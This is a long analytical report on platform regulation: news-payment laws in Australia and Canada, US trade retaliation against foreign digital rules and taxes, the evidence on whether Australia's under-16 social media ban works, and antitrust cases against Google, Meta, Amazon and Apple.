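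On February 18, 2021, a week before Australia's parliament passed a law to make platforms pay publishers for news, Facebook removed news from its Australian service. It also removed pages belonging to health departments, charities and emergency services. Five days later the government agreed to change the law so that a minister would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before designating it, and give it a month's notice. Facebook then restored the news. Facebook and Google signed deals that reportedly brought publishers at least A$200 million a year, without the government ever having to designate a platform.

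Both sides could claim the other had given way, but Meta's position was stronger in the long run. In March 2024 it announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The government could have designated it, but Meta could then have removed the news again.

Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers, and in August Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. That month, wildfires forced about 20,000 people out of Yellowknife, in northern Canada, and they could not share news reports about the fires on Facebook. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused Meta of putting profit ahead of safety, but the company was still blocking news more than two years later.

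Google had also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year. The difference between the two companies makes sense if a company withdraws the regulated part of a service when that would cost it less than obeying the law and less than it expects to lose by defying it. People expect a search engine to find news, so removing it would have made Google's main product worse. Meta, which did remove news, said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and traffic data from the first weeks showed Canadians using Facebook about as much as before. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that after a year news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram.

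Canada's law therefore hurt many of the publishers it was supposed to help, though the payments from Google offset some of the damage. In December 2024 the Australian government announced a plan to stop Meta from avoiding payment by removing news. Large platforms would owe a charge on their Australian revenue whether or not they carried news, and could reduce it by making deals with publishers. But a charge on the revenue of a few large platforms looks much like a digital services tax, which Washington opposes.

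### Malaysia's identity checks

Malaysia planned to make social media companies check users' government IDs from June 2026, as part of a ban on accounts for under-16s. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that the companies declined to comply and the government quietly postponed the rule until January 2027. The companies reportedly said that handling so many IDs would create security risks and that the rules were unworkable.

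The companies accepted Australia's age limit, at least formally, though Australia has only about 27 million people, so Malaysia's population of about 35 million doesn't seem too small to matter to them. Australians do spend more online, so each is worth more to an advertiser. Australia's rule is also cheaper for platforms to follow and less alarming to users, because it forbids platforms to make a government document the only way of proving age.

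Several companies refused in Malaysia, whereas X was alone in Brazil, where people could still use Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Blocking every major platform at once would anger nearly every voter with a phone, so each company has less reason to fear a block when the others refuse too. Civil-liberties groups share the companies' worry about identity documents, so Malaysia may have been right to delay the rule, even if it did so under pressure.

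### Washington's case

The Trump administration says that foreign governments are censoring Americans. After the fine on X, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote, "The days of censoring Americans online are over." A global platform usually prefers a single set of rules, because separate rules for each country are expensive. If the EU threatens a company with a fine based on its worldwide revenue, the company may tighten its rules everywhere and remove Americans' posts that the First Amendment would bar the US government from censoring.

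One country's orders to a platform can restrict speech in another, which is a reason to object to any order that reaches beyond a country's borders. Some orders from the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes concerned people living in the United States, so Washington has a fair complaint against Brazil. The objection doesn't fit the European Commission's fine against X well, because the Commission punished X over check marks, advertising records and access to data, not for leaving posts up. Platforms routinely hide a post in one country while showing it elsewhere. When a platform applies a European rule to Americans, it has often chosen to do so because it is cheaper.

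The administration's other complaint is that foreign rules work like tariffs on American firms. Nearly all the companies the DMA covers are American, and so are most of those that pay digital services taxes. Trump wrote that the United States was "not a 'PIGGYBANK' for Europe". The Chinese news report *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying that the EU's fines on Google alone exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute.

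European regulators reply that the rules apply to every company in their market. The gatekeepers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the Commission has also pursued the Chinese shopping sites AliExpress and Temu. After the X fine, the French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) said that compliance with the DSA was "not optional but obligatory". The Chinese cases are good evidence against the claim that Europe regulates only American companies, but they can't show whether the EU would be as strict with a European company, because Europe has no social network or search engine of comparable size.

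The comparison with tariffs fits digital services taxes better than fines. A company can avoid a fine by following the rules, but it can't avoid the tax that way, and the tax's high revenue thresholds exempt most local firms. France has charged a 3% tax since 2019. Emmanuel Macron argues that Europe has every right to such a tax because the United States doesn't observe international tax agreements, according to Charter 97's *Politico* (2026). He has a point. Several governments had offered to drop their taxes once a global agreement let them tax more of the profits made from their residents, but the Trump administration disowned that agreement on its first day in office in 2025.

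### Tariffs, investigations and visa bans

Canada gave way fastest. Its 3% digital services tax applied to revenue going back to 2022, and the first payments, which American companies estimated at about $2 billion, were due on June 30, 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27, and two days later Canada withdrew it and the talks resumed. In October, less than four months later, Trump broke them off again over an anti-tariff television advertisement from the province of Ontario.

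Washington treated Brazil most harshly. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing court orders to American social media companies and Bolsonaro's trial for plotting a coup. The US trade representative opened an investigation that covered Brazil's treatment of platforms. The administration revoked the visas of Moraes and other judges, and used a law meant for corrupt officials and human rights abusers to freeze any American assets Moraes had.

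The visa bans later reached Europe. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the X fine, the State Department barred five people it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, who helped create the DSA as a European commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed lives legally in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Four of the five held no public office and had mostly published research, helped victims of online abuse or criticized companies, so punishing them is hard to justify as a defense of free speech.

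Tariffs remain Washington's main threat. On June 26, 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened tariffs of 100% over digital services taxes. Accounts of the threat's scope differ. Euronews' *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over EU digital tax* (2026) describes a threat against Europe if it introduces such a tax, while Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* limits the threat to EU countries planning new ones. Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026) applies it to any country that has one, which would include Britain.

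Tariff threats now take longer to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump had been imposing almost at will, including most of those on Brazil. He has since relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the government finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. Section 301 requires an investigation for each country and time for public comment.

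Section 301 lets Washington choose where to retaliate. A fine on Google can lead to a tariff on French wine or German cars, whose makers then have a reason to lobby their own governments. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom Feng interviewed, sees this as the law's most damaging feature and thinks the United States is turning a tool for trade disputes into a general economic weapon.

### Where the disputes stand

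The dispute with the EU worsened in July 2026. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked Trump to investigate both the DSA and the DMA. The Commission fined Google two days later. The next day, Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation and predicted that the fines would be "entirely reversed". The fines have not been reversed, and four months later Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, still listed an investigation of "digital discrimination" among upcoming investigations.

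The United States has meanwhile moved ahead with tariffs on other grounds. New tariffs on more than 60 countries took effect in July, officially because those countries had failed to keep out goods made with forced labor. On November 25 the trade representative made findings against 14 economies, including the EU and South Korea, over their manufacturing capacity, not their digital rules (USTR, 2026). The draft tariffs, capped at 15% for the EU and South Korea, are not in effect, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027.

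European leaders are nonetheless discussing a new digital tax. António Costa, who chairs their summits, has proposed a levy on companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue to help pay for the EU's budget from 2028 to 2034. Peters (2026), in *Digital Services Tax*, gives the rate as 3% and sets out the opposition of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies. Ireland and Malta oppose it too, Raw Story reports, and Sweden objects on principle to new EU-wide taxes. Since a tax of this kind needs every member state's approval, it may fail even without pressure from Trump.

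Britain kept both its 2% digital services tax and the Online Safety Act when it signed a trade deal with Washington in May 2025. In December 2025 Washington suspended a separate technology agreement, reportedly in part over digital rules. Britain has since gone further, and Perrino lists it among the countries that have passed or introduced an age limit for social media. Fines under the Online Safety Act are hard to enforce against smaller American sites with no staff or assets in Britain. When Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, 4chan's lawyers said the site would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

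Brazil did not reverse its court's decisions. It convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 and passed its child-protection law the same month. In November, Washington exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff, mainly because Americans were complaining about grocery prices. In December, it lifted the sanctions on Moraes. The manufacturing investigation covers neither Brazil nor Britain.

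South Korea has been more accommodating. Its bill to restrain dominant platforms had stalled, partly because of American objections. In November 2025 the government promised in a joint statement with the United States that its rules on platforms would not discriminate against American companies. The promise is vague enough to allow new rules, but it gives Washington something to cite whenever South Korea proposes them.

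### Who held firm

If market size decided these disputes, governments of countries with the most users would have held firm and those of small countries would have yielded. The figures below are approximate. The export share is the percentage of each economy's goods exports that went to the United States in 2024, excluding trade between member states for the EU.

| | Population | Export share | Response to American pressure |
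|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 18% | Ended its 6% tax on online advertising |
| EU | 450 million | 21% | Kept fining companies; eased some privacy and AI rules |
| Brazil | 212 million | 12% | Kept its court rulings and passed a new law |
| Britain | 69 million | 16% | Kept its tax and its safety law |
| South Korea | 52 million | 19% | Promised equal treatment; platform bill stalled |
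| Canada | 41 million | 76% | Withdrew its digital services tax |

Market size explains part of the pattern. The two smallest economies in the table gave in, and the EU and Brazil mostly held firm. But India, which has more people than all the others combined, gave up its tax in April 2025, before Trump's main tariffs took effect. Britain conceded less than South Korea, though it is not much larger.

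A large market mainly helps a government against companies, because it raises *L*, the profit they would lose by leaving. Against Washington, how much a country stands to lose matters more. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States and could hardly risk a long dispute over one tax. Brazil sells more to China than to the United States. South Korea's export share is no higher than the EU's, but it also relies on American troops for protection against North Korea.

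The EU also needs unity, because its size would help little if Trump could bargain with its members one at a time. Analysts cited in *Facing barbs and pressure from Trump, Europe's leaders close ranks* (Zampano and McNeil, 2026) say his attacks on European leaders have made this harder by drawing them together. In Brazil, Trump tied his demands to Bolsonaro's trial, so President Lula could not have met them without appearing to give up the courts' independence.

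The outcome also depends on what Washington asks for. None of the six governments repealed a law on illegal content or children's safety. They gave up taxes or let bills stall, which is easier because few voters would miss a tax on online advertising, while many support age limits. Even the EU made concessions of this less visible kind. Context reports that the Commission moved to ease parts of its privacy and AI rules after intense pressure from the US government and companies such as Apple and Meta. European business groups had wanted some of the same changes, so American pressure was probably not the only cause. Nobody outside the Commission can count the fines it withheld or delayed because it was worried about tariffs.

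A threat is also less effective if giving in doesn't end it. Canada dropped its tax but lost its trade talks again, and India faced tariffs of 50% within months of ending its own tax. European governments have noticed, and in November an EU diplomat asked Politico, "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?"

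## Whether age limits on social media work

Several governments that gave up digital taxes or stalled platform bills under American pressure kept their child-safety laws, and age limits for social media are spreading. These limits are the clearest test of whether rules made under public pressure deliver what politicians promise, because anyone can check whether children below the set age still have accounts. Competition laws are harder to judge, since they may take a decade to change a market and people disagree about what success would look like. Australia has now had an age limit for a year.

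### What Australia's law requires

Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act, which took effect on December 10, 2025, requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children who keep accounts break no law, and neither do their parents. *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, notes that parents can't give permission for an account and that the law doesn't cover online games or messaging services such as WhatsApp.

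Each company has to work out whether the law applies to it, and the courts settle any dispute. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, listed ten platforms that it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

The act doesn't specify which technology counts as a reasonable step. In its guidance, eSafety told companies to find and close underage accounts, stop children from opening new ones or changing their birthday, and offer a way to appeal. It also said asking users their age is not enough on its own.

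In June 2026 the Australian government announced plans to double the maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. eSafety would also gain the power to demand documents from age-check providers and app stores (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026) and to obtain companies' board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). The law also faces legal challenges, with hearings due in November (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026).

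The law restricts accounts and not viewing, so a 12-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in.

### The first three months

*Early days, early insights* (2026), by the regulator eSafety, surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
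| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used YouTube in the past four weeks | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Used TikTok in the past four weeks | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Used messaging services daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

The share of children with social media accounts, a fairer measure of the law than overall use, fell by about a fifth. YouTube accounts fell most, from 33% of children to 23%, while the small drop on Instagram could have been chance. Journalists mostly reported that more than eight in ten children were still using social media. That figure makes the law look less effective than it is, because it mainly reflects YouTube, which children may legally watch without an account.

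About 13% of the children had lost all their accounts, but most of them were still using a restricted platform without an account. Children said they used social media as often as before, and two-thirds said the law had made no difference to them.

When eSafety asked children why they still had an account, the most common reason, given by half of them, was that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. For 37%, the account listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 11% had help from their parents, and 7% had used a virtual private network (VPN).

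Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23% to 33%, an unwelcome side effect. Some parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem, and some children may have become more secretive.

The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the law. The children were also about four months older the second time, at an age when social media use normally increases, which could hide part of the law's effect. But some children may not admit to a government agency that they have a forbidden account, which could make the effect look larger than it is.

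The government prefers to cite the number of accounts removed. Social Media Today reports that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million by the time of eSafety's first compliance report, and the government's count later passed 5 million. But Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15. Applying eSafety's survey results to all of them, and counting one account per child on each platform, gives about 2.7 million accounts in active use before the law and 2.2 million after it. Most of the removed accounts must therefore have been unused, duplicates or soon replaced.

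### The BMJ study

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, a study published in the BMJ medical journal, recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law began and surveyed 408 of them again three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the previous week. The researchers asked them how they got in:

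| Way of reaching restricted platforms | Aged 12–13 | Aged 14–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account | 54% | 68% |
| Someone else's account | 29% | 9% |
| A fake account | 15% | 19% |
| A private browser window | 11% | 6% |
| A VPN or proxy server | 3% | 2% |

The younger children often borrowed an account, perhaps from a parent or older sibling. Fake accounts, with false details such as the user's age, were slightly more common among the older children.

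The researchers also tried to measure the law's effect with a method called regression discontinuity. A teenager who turned 16 last month is much like one who will turn 16 next month, except that the law applies only to the younger one. If the law works, daily use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

The researchers found no clear jump in daily use at age 16, but the test was too weak to detect one. The estimate relied on only 49 participants just under 16 and 38 just over it. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83, so the study could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 45 points, which would be a very large effect for any law, and they acknowledge that the study was underpowered.

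The simpler before-and-after figures are slightly more favorable to the law. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, so the gap between the two groups grew by 18 percentage points. But the older group is not an ideal comparison, because it had only about 100 people and 16-year-olds are also getting driving permits and changing schools. Participants reported their own use, and two-thirds lived in one state, New South Wales. Barnes and colleagues recruited partly through advertisements on social media, which may have attracted families who use it heavily.

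Both evaluations are good evidence that many children kept their accounts, since a survey can establish that without a comparison group. They are much weaker evidence of how much the law reduced use, and both are consistent with a modest reduction.

### Why teenagers stay until their friends leave

The experiment on American students suggested that a ban could help teenagers stuck on social media because their peers use it, since many would leave TikTok if everyone else did. To see whether Australia's ban had done this, some of the same economists surveyed 835 teenagers there four months after it took effect. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that only about one in four of those aged 14 and 15 were complying. Teenagers said they would want about two-thirds of their peers to comply before they did.

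Suppose everyone in a school year of 120 students has that same threshold, so each stays off social media only if at least 80 do. If 30 are off it, each of them sees 90 classmates still using it and goes back. If 90 are off it, the remaining 30 have a reason to leave too. The same law can therefore end with nearly everyone on social media or nearly everyone off it, depending on whether the first round of enforcement gets at least 80 students off.

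A revised version of *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance with Australia's age limit fell to about 5% two months later. Teenagers also thought that those who complied were less popular, which would discourage anyone who cared about popularity from being among the first to leave.

The fall fits the theory, but weak age checks could also explain it. If platforms rarely check ages, children who lost an account will gradually open another, whatever their friends are doing. The two-thirds figure is also based on what teenagers said they would want, and people often predict their own behavior poorly.

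The 5% figure may be too low. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study in JAMA Pediatrics that surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July. It found that 105 had kept or opened at least one account, while the other 23% had none. The teenagers' daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and the other survey may have defined compliance as something other than having no account. TechSpot reports that a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in memory of Molly Russell, found that 61% of Australians aged 12 to 15 who had accounts before the ban still had access to at least one.

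More encouragingly, the eSafety survey found that fewer children believed most others their age used social media, and that the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 23% to 17%. This drop was clearest among parents of children aged 10 to 12. Children who have never had an account have less to lose by waiting, so the law may do more for them than for 15-year-olds who already had hundreds of followers.

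### How a platform estimates an age

Platforms can use age inference, which means guessing a user's age from behavior, such as which accounts they follow and when they are online. Users don't have to do anything, but Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) expresses "serious doubts" about some age inference systems and warns that they may have missed large numbers of children.

With facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie and software estimates how old the face looks. The software is trained on many photographs of people of known ages and doesn't need to identify the user. A well-designed system also includes liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera and not a photograph of someone older. Ofcom found that some services had left this out.

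Because age estimates are imprecise, Ofcom also recommends setting a challenge age above the minimum age, much as some shops ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. Users who appear to be over the challenge age get in, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. A higher challenge age stops more children but makes more adults show documents.

The size of that trade-off depends on the software's error rate. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best program in its tests on visa photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average. Take a platform with an age limit of 16 and 100 users of each age from 13 to 59. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, are the same size at every age and lean neither way. An average error of 3.1 years then corresponds to a standard deviation *σ* of about 3.9 years. If the challenge age is *T*, the chance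 that someone aged *a* has to show a document is

Φ((*T* − *a*) / *σ*)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If each user is halfway between birthdays, and no child can produce a document showing an age of 16, the results are these:

| | Challenge age 16 | Challenge age 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 13–15 stopped, out of 300 | 194 | 285 |
| 16- and 17-year-olds who must show a document, out of 200 | 80 | 169 |
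| Adults who must show a document, out of 4,200 | 75 | 349 |
| Adults who must show a document per child stopped | 0.4 | 1.2 |

With a challenge age of 16, the software lets in about a third of the children, including almost half of the 15-year-olds. Similarly, an Australian parent in the eSafety survey said their children, aged 13 and 15, had both passed as over 16. Raising the challenge age to 21 stops 91 more children but requires 274 more adults to show a document, about three for each extra child stopped.

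More accurate software would help a good deal. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, reports an average error of just over one year for teenagers. If the error were 1.2 years at every age, a challenge age of 18 would stop 294 of the 300 children and require documents from only 59 adults, about one for every five children. But nearly three-quarters of 16- and 17-year-olds would still need a document to join a service they are legally old enough to use.

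The ratio also depends on how many children use the platform. If there were 30 users at each age from 13 to 15 instead of 100, a platform using the higher challenge age in the table would require documents from about four adults for each child it stopped. The example leaves out children who borrow an adult's document or try again wearing makeup, and adults who would rather quit than show their face.

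### The drinking-age comparison

The Australian government has compared its social media ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink before the legal age, but few people see that as a reason to let shops sell them alcohol.

Some evidence supports the comparison. The economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin found in 2009 that the death rate among young Americans rises by about 9% at 21, when they can legally buy alcohol. Many had been drinking for years by then, so the limit had apparently reduced drinking among some of them even though people often broke it. Carpenter and Dobkin used the same method as the BMJ study, but with national death records instead of data on 87 teenagers.

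However, a shop can refuse to sell alcohol to a teenager every time, whereas a social media account that passes one age check may stay open for years. A 15-year-old who doesn't drink can also still go to a party, but one who leaves Snapchat may not hear about it. Because teenagers want to be where their friends are, a limit that only a quarter of them obey may not last.

A drinking age can delay the first drink of 12-year-olds even if it fails to stop 17-year-olds from drinking. Barnes and colleagues think the age limit may likewise do most for children who have not yet started using social media, and they say its full effects may not be visible for a decade. That is plausible, but then the law's defenders can't claim success yet either. Even if the law reduces use, any gain in mental health depends on how much harm social media does, which is disputed.

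### How much enforcement would change

Defenders of the ban mostly blame weak enforcement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said when announcing the higher penalties that "big tech are not doing enough to comply with the law". In its March compliance update, eSafety criticized platforms for inviting children who had earlier given an age under 16 to prove they were old enough. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that the platforms had barely switched the checks on, so nobody has properly tested the law.

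The association would benefit from more age checks, but the evidence supports much of its argument. Half the children who kept an account told eSafety that a platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Amrit Kaur Purba wrote in a commentary on the BMJ study, quoted by Psychiatric News, that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one".

Still, a government is responsible for writing a law it can enforce. Australia gave companies a year to prepare but let them choose their own methods, and a company that relied on weak checks kept its young users and the advertising revenue they bring. In the JAMA Pediatrics study, 60 of the 136 teenagers said a platform had asked them to verify their age, yet 105 had an account, so at least 29 of those who were asked still had an account on some platform. More checks will reduce underage accounts only if the checks are hard to pass.

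Stronger enforcement will probably also lead more children to use workarounds. Few Australian teenagers used a VPN in the first months, but most did not need one. In Britain, 5% of children told Ofcom they had bypassed an age check, 16% thought they could, and 25% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. People use VPNs for other reasons too, and Ofcom cautions that children may not report everything they do.

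Britain's experience with pornography is the best evidence that age checks can work at scale. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required strong age checks on services that allow pornography. Ofcom counted more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the following six months, 23 times as many as in the six months before. The ten most popular pornography sites all introduced checks, and many of the sites that introduced them lost a large share of their visitors. But some sites without checks became more popular, and almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks.

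Part of this lesson applies to social media. Strong checks clearly reduce visits to the sites that use them. A teenager can switch from one pornography site to another in seconds, but an obscure social network is of little use to teenagers whose friends aren't on it. Switching should therefore be a smaller problem for social media, provided that every popular platform enforces the limit at the same time. In Australia, the shares of children using Pinterest and BeReal, which are not on eSafety's list, rose by 5 and 2 percentage points respectively.

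### What other governments have chosen

Other governments are drawing different lessons from Australia:

| | Main rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts under 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| Britain | No access to specified social media under 16 | Due in spring 2027 |
| France | No social media under 15 | Struck down in August 2026; the president has promised a new version |
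| Brazil | Platforms must link under-16s' accounts to a parent's account | In force since March 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | No accounts under 13, limited accounts until 15 | Proposed in September 2026 |

The British government has copied Australia's age limit but wants stricter checks. Platforms would have to use methods that are "highly effective", which Ofcom judges by their accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) sets out which methods would meet that standard. *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) lists them: photo identification, digital identity services, bank information and facial age estimation. Seven methods are available for checking that users are 18. Griffiths (2026) explained in a letter from Ofcom to the government that some of these are not available at 16. A credit card, for instance,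 can prove that someone is an adult, but not that a younger user is 16.

About 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving license, so some will have to get a document to use services that are legally open to them. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many adults will also have to verify their age. Britain's approach addresses Australia's main failure more directly than any other in the table, but it also places the largest burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

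France's ban failed in court partly because it gave parents no say, whereas Brazil's law gives them the central role. It requires platforms to link a younger teenager's account to a parent's, which should prevent children from using social media without their parents' knowledge, a problem eSafety found. But the law depends on parents having the time and skill to supervise, and it does nothing for a teenager whose parents set no limits. It also doesn't solve the collective trap, because it doesn't get friends to leave together.

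Canada's proposed Online Harms Act of 2024 would have required platforms to build in protections for children, such as safer default settings, without setting a minimum age. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Protecting children this way avoids pushing them onto borrowed accounts, where they look like adults. The platform still needs to know which users are children, unless it gives everyone the safer version.

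The EU KIDS Act would bar children under 13 from having accounts, and under the leaked draft, parents would open limited accounts for those aged 13 and 14. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text and may change it considerably.

Limited accounts are a sensible response to the tipping-point problem. A 14-year-old who can still message classmates gives up much less by obeying than one who must leave the platform, so the law wouldn't need two-thirds of the class to comply at once. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok already set a minimum age of 13, which makes the ban for younger children a smaller change than it may seem.

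With two limits, software would also have to tell 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds and 14-year-olds from 15-year-olds, but even Yoti's published error is more than a year. Identity documents would settle many cases, and children in a number of EU countries have identity cards. The leaked draft's lighter check on existing accounts would spare most adults a stricter one, but it could repeat Australia's mistake by missing children who signed up too young with a false birthday. Half the Australian children who kept their accounts said that a platform hadn't asked their age.

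## Whether competition law has reduced the firms' power

People disagree about what competition law should achieve, so its success is hard to judge. Lina Khan objected that merchants depended on Amazon. By that standard, fines and court victories matter only if they leave businesses and users less dependent on the largest technology firms. American governments have been suing these firms for six years, and the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has bound the firms since March 2024. Although the firms have lost most of the big rulings, they have kept nearly all of their businesses.

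### Suing afterwards or setting duties in advance

In an American monopoly case, the government must define a market, show that the company dominates it, and show that the company stayed dominant by shutting out rivals and not just by having a better product. A judge chooses a remedy only after the government has proved all of this, and appeals follow.

Europe has long had similar law, and enforcement there is just as slow. The European Commission opened its case about Google's shopping results in November 2010 and decided it in June 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision only in 2024. The DMA, which sets firms' duties in advance, has been quicker. The Commission took 28 months to decide a DMA case against Google for again favoring its own services in search results, compared with 79 months for the shopping case.

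Britain and Japan have since passed their own laws of this type.

| | Companies covered | Duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Markets Act | Seven gatekeepers, including Apple and Google | One list for all of them | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches |
| Britain: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Google and Apple, designated in October 2025 | Written for each company | 10% of worldwide turnover |
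| Japan: smartphone law | Apple and Google | One list, for phone software and search | 20% of the relevant turnover in Japan |

The British design lets the regulator tailor rules to each company, but it has to negotiate every requirement separately. In February 2026 it accepted commitments from Apple and Google on how they review and rank apps, instead of imposing binding rules. Japan's law took full effect in December 2025. Apple then let rival app stores onto Japanese iPhones and cut its top commission on in-app sales from 30% to 26%, including payment processing. Developers pay less as a result, but probably still more than they would in a competitive market.

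### Five American cases

| Defendant | Sued | Result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (search) | October 2020 | Lost, August 2024 | No breakup; both sides are appealing |
| Meta | December 2020 | Won, November 2025 | The FTC has appealed |
| Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | Lost, April 2025 | No breakup; must open its tools to rivals |
| Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | Trial due in February 2027 |
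| Apple | March 2024 | None yet | Awaiting trial |

The Amazon case is the closest to Khan's original argument. The FTC accuses the company of punishing merchants who charge less on other websites, which would keep prices up everywhere. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a separate case about tricking people into Prime subscriptions. That payment, which the Niskanen Center lists among the results of the techlash, did nothing for merchants.

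### How AI softened the search remedy

Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly with exclusive deals of this kind. A year later he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. But he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement.

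Chatbots had become popular in the meantime. Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades, so he saw less need for a drastic remedy. He extended the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini chatbot and let AI companies apply for the search data. He also worried about the companies that receive Google's payments, such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and gets most of its revenue from Google. If Apple had kept Google as its default anyway, a ban on the payments would have saved Google $20 billion a year.

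Vaheesan, whose employer supported the government in court, replies that Apple and Samsung can manage without the money and doubts that AI threatens Google's position. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that AI has so far done the opposite of what Mehta expected. Apple's choice of Gemini in January 2026 to power a new version of its assistant, Siri, supports that view. Still, Mehta was right that a new kind of rival had arrived, since ChatGPT won hundreds of millions of users without a court's help.

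His conclusion doesn't follow as easily, because Google can use the same payments against AI rivals. State governments told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with American desktop users, gives some idea of what different remedies would do. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers paid people to try Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it. When they switched people's default to Bing, many never switched back. They also estimated that giving Bing access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that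 lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%.

On this evidence, changing the default does far more to reduce Google's power than sharing data or offering users a choice. That counts against Mehta's remedy, although a ban on payments would change the default only if Apple then picked another search engine. A start-up with little data of its own might also gain more from Google's data than Microsoft would.

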